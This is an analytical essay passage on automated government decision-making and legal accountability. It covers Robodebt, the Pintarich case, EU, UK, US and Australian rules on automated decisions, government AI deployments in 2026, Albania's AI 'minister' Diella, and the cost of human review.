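Neither system could plan, choose its own tools or depart from its instructions. Robodebt only did arithmetic, so it had almost no autonomy in IMDA's sense, but its action-space was large because it could put half a million people in debt. The unpredictability of machines therefore can't explain these failures. Officials could have predicted exactly what Robodebt would do to the shop assistant, and some officials did predict it.

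Most of the failures were of kinds that predate computers. Officials hid legal advice, forums lacked information or power, and challenging a decision took more effort than most people could manage. Carney cites research that attributes similar failures in other countries to secrecy, complex appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid.

CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports the royal commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". Staff calculating debts by hand raised about 20,000 a year, and the software raised that many in a week. Staff would presumably also have noticed that someone's payslips stopped in June.

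More capable systems could make such a failure harder to prove. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that averaging was wrong. Carney doubts that, under the rules at the time, the scheme would have ended without a change of government if it had been lawful but inaccurate, or had used machine learning. If an AI agent had weighed hundreds of details about each person, every victim might have had a slightly different complaint, and Amato's victory might not have helped the others.

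### Whether a decision needs a mind

Public law usually gives a power to a named office, such as a minister or a tax commissioner, and officials use it on the office-holder's behalf. If software produces the result, a court may have to decide whether anyone used the power.

The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court. Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this figure included interest. The official had not read the letter before the system sent it. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that he still owed most of the interest.

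All three judges thought the letter most naturally meant that the payment would settle everything. Two nevertheless ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act. The official had decided only to give Pintarich more time, so nobody had decided to cancel the interest. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

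Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, writing that automated systems were making the traditional idea of a decision out of date. He said a court should ask how the agency normally works and how the public would understand its actions. Otherwise, he worried, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between what its official thought and what its computer sent.

Kerr's approach is better suited to AI agents. Under the majority's test, a letter that an agent wrote with no official involved might never count as a decision. The agency could then withdraw a favourable letter whenever it liked, and a person who received an unfavourable one might have trouble appealing, because tribunals generally review decisions. The judges in *Quoine* split in much the same way over the absurdly priced bitcoin trades. *Deliberation and automation* (Ng and O'Sullivan, 2019) also argues for a more flexible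 meaning of "decision". But the High Court declined to hear Pintarich's appeal, so the majority's view stands.

Legislation can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own, as Australia's law on registering business names does. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (March 2026) told departments that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. Such a provision establishes whose decision it is, but it cannot supply the thinking that the judges in *Pintarich* were looking for, so a legislature should be careful about which powers it gives to computers. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a law permits them and the official would have had no discretion.

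### Rights against automated decisions

Other rules focus on the person affected by a decision. They differ mainly in whether a human must be involved before the decision or only if someone complains.

| Where | When a significant decision can be fully automated | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | A human to intervene, and a chance to comment and contest the decision |
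| United Kingdom | Generally, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records | Information about the decision, and the same chances to comment, contest it and reach a human |
| US federal agencies | If "high-impact" AI meets minimum standards for testing, monitoring and oversight | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |
| Australian federal agencies | If legislation expressly authorises it | The appeal rights that apply to the decision in question |

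Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It seems an agency could avoid the rule by having an employee click a button after the software has finished.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far an organization can avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have to.

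The *SCHUFA* judgment should matter to governments too. If Dutch caseworkers had relied heavily on the tax authority's risk scores, a parent could have argued that the score was the decision, even if a person signed the letter. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A government can still legislate exceptions to the basic ban, but it must include safeguards.

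Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the inherited European rule with a more permissive one, in force since February 2026. It counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click of approval should not make it a human decision. But for most decisions, an agency can now let software refuse a claim and have a person review it only if the claimant objects. Robodebt suggests that few claimants would object. The tribunal figure of one in 2,000 excludes people who asked only for an internal review, and nobody knows how many did, but even a much higher rate would leave most errors uncorrected.

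The American rules come from a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to agencies in April 2025. Agencies had a year to make existing high-impact systems comply or stop using them, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so someone whose benefits an agency stopped would normally have to rely on older law, such as the constitutional right to a hearing.

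Australia's reform is unfinished. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of automated systems, publication of their rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. Three years later, the Australian Government promised to "develop a framework" in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill, though bills from independents seldom pass. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require explanations and a public register of systems, and would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

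A new tribunal has replaced the old one, and its leaders can refer systemic problems to ministers and departments, which must report back within three months. Carney welcomes this but notes that nothing guarantees a remedy. An advisory council declined to investigate the first problem the tribunal referred. From 10 December 2026, privacy law also requires agencies to disclose that they use personal information in significant automated decisions, but not to explain how the systems work. The automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents had helped to hide Robodebt, but the government rejected the commission's proposal to end it.

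### What governments let AI do in 2026

Governments announce AI projects long before the systems do anything, so it is worth separating the two. These systems were operating, at least for a time:

- Since January 2026, companies working for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, have used AI in six states to help assess requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make any refusal. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to want refusals.
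- In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff AI agents for tasks such as managing meetings and helping with product reviews. Staff can choose whether to use them.
- Australia has automatically suspended and cancelled unemployed people's payments. Carney describes how the department paused some cancellations after discovering that the software did not match the law, which had changed in 2022. In December 2025 it promised that public servants would always be involved in these penalties.

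In January 2026, the British government announced a plan to build an assistant for its website, starting with guidance for job seekers. It had chosen Anthropic to help build it. An assistant of this kind would advise people about public services without deciding what they are entitled to.

The Australian payment system is the simplest of these, and the only one that stopped anyone's income by itself. Official lists of AI projects can miss such systems because people do not think of old rule-based software as AI. For its review *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) had to search 23 agencies' websites to see what each told the public about the automated decisions that legislation allowed it to make.

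### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, which is government purchasing from private companies. Albania has a long history of corruption in public contracts, and Rama promised that Diella would end it.

Diella was already an assistant on the government's online services website. By that month it had helped to issue about 36,600 documents, according to official figures. The government planned for it to award contracts and said it would introduce this step by step. Diella also appeared in parliament as a woman in traditional dress in a three-minute video speech, while opposition members protested.

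A speech is the easy part of a minister's relationship with parliament. Most of a minister's other duties look different when a system holds the title:

| Duty | What a system could do | Who must do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Set policy for contracts | Compare the likely effects of different rules | Rama and his Cabinet, who choose between them |
| Explain an award | List each bidder's scores | The officials who chose the criteria and their weights |
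| Answer members' questions | Generate answers from the records | Someone who can promise a change and suffer for lying |
| Correct a wrong award | Score the bids again | Officials, an appeal body or a court with power to cancel it |
| Resign or face dismissal | Nothing, since being switched off costs it nothing | Rama |

The president's decree appointing Albania's government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Legally, then, he has taken charge of procurement and uses software to help with it.

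The arrangement still weakens parliament. When a human minister mishandles a contract, members can press the prime minister to dismiss her, and he may do so to save himself. With Diella, only Rama can be held responsible, so a serious penalty would mean bringing down the government. The majority that elected him is unlikely to do that over one bad contract.

Contracts can still be rigged even if nobody can bribe the system that awards them, because a company could bribe the official who writes the criteria or decides which bids the system receives. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Diella might make some kinds of cheating easier to detect if outsiders could inspect its scores and instructions, but it would not need the title of minister for that.

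### Better records or a person to confront

Automation could plausibly make governments more accountable. A claimant's result can depend on which caseworker opens her file. Software can apply the same rule to everyone and record each step, so an auditor can test it on thousands of cases in an afternoon. If the rule is wrong, the agency can find everyone it affected and pay them back without waiting for each to complain. The royal commission itself accepted that automation done well could make services faster and more accessible.

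Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, applied its rules consistently but kept poor records. The department had not labelled the cases, so when the royal commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal, officials had to read through debt files by hand, looking for suspiciously even earnings. An agency has to choose to keep good records, and one with something to hide has a reason not to. Consistency can also spread a mistake, because a faulty program harms everyone it assesses, while a caseworker who misunderstands the rules harms only the people on her list.

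The opposing argument is that automation removes the official a citizen can confront. The shop assistant could have shown a caseworker her dismissal letter, but an online form might have no place for it. A caseworker can also notice that a rule produces nonsense and tell her managers, or refuse to apply it. The royal commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to do this.

But dealing with officials and judges did not protect the Dutch parents. An official, like any reviewer, can help only if she is free to change the result, and a call-centre worker who reads from a screen does not have that freedom.

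The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different decisions. An agency could let software approve straightforward claims, where a mistake costs the state some money and the claimant has nothing to dispute. A person with authority to overrule the software would speak to the claimant before the agency refused a claim, stopped a payment or demanded money back. Medicare's rule on refusals provides some of this protection, though a clinician paid to cut spending is a poor substitute for a neutral official.

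Such conversations are affordable even at Robodebt's scale. If 20,000 people a week each had a half-hour call before receiving a debt notice, the calls would take 10,000 hours. A team of 334 could make them if each person spent 30 hours a week on calls. At A$100,000 each, the team would cost about A$33 million a year. The A$565 million that Robodebt lost would have paid for the team for about 17 years.
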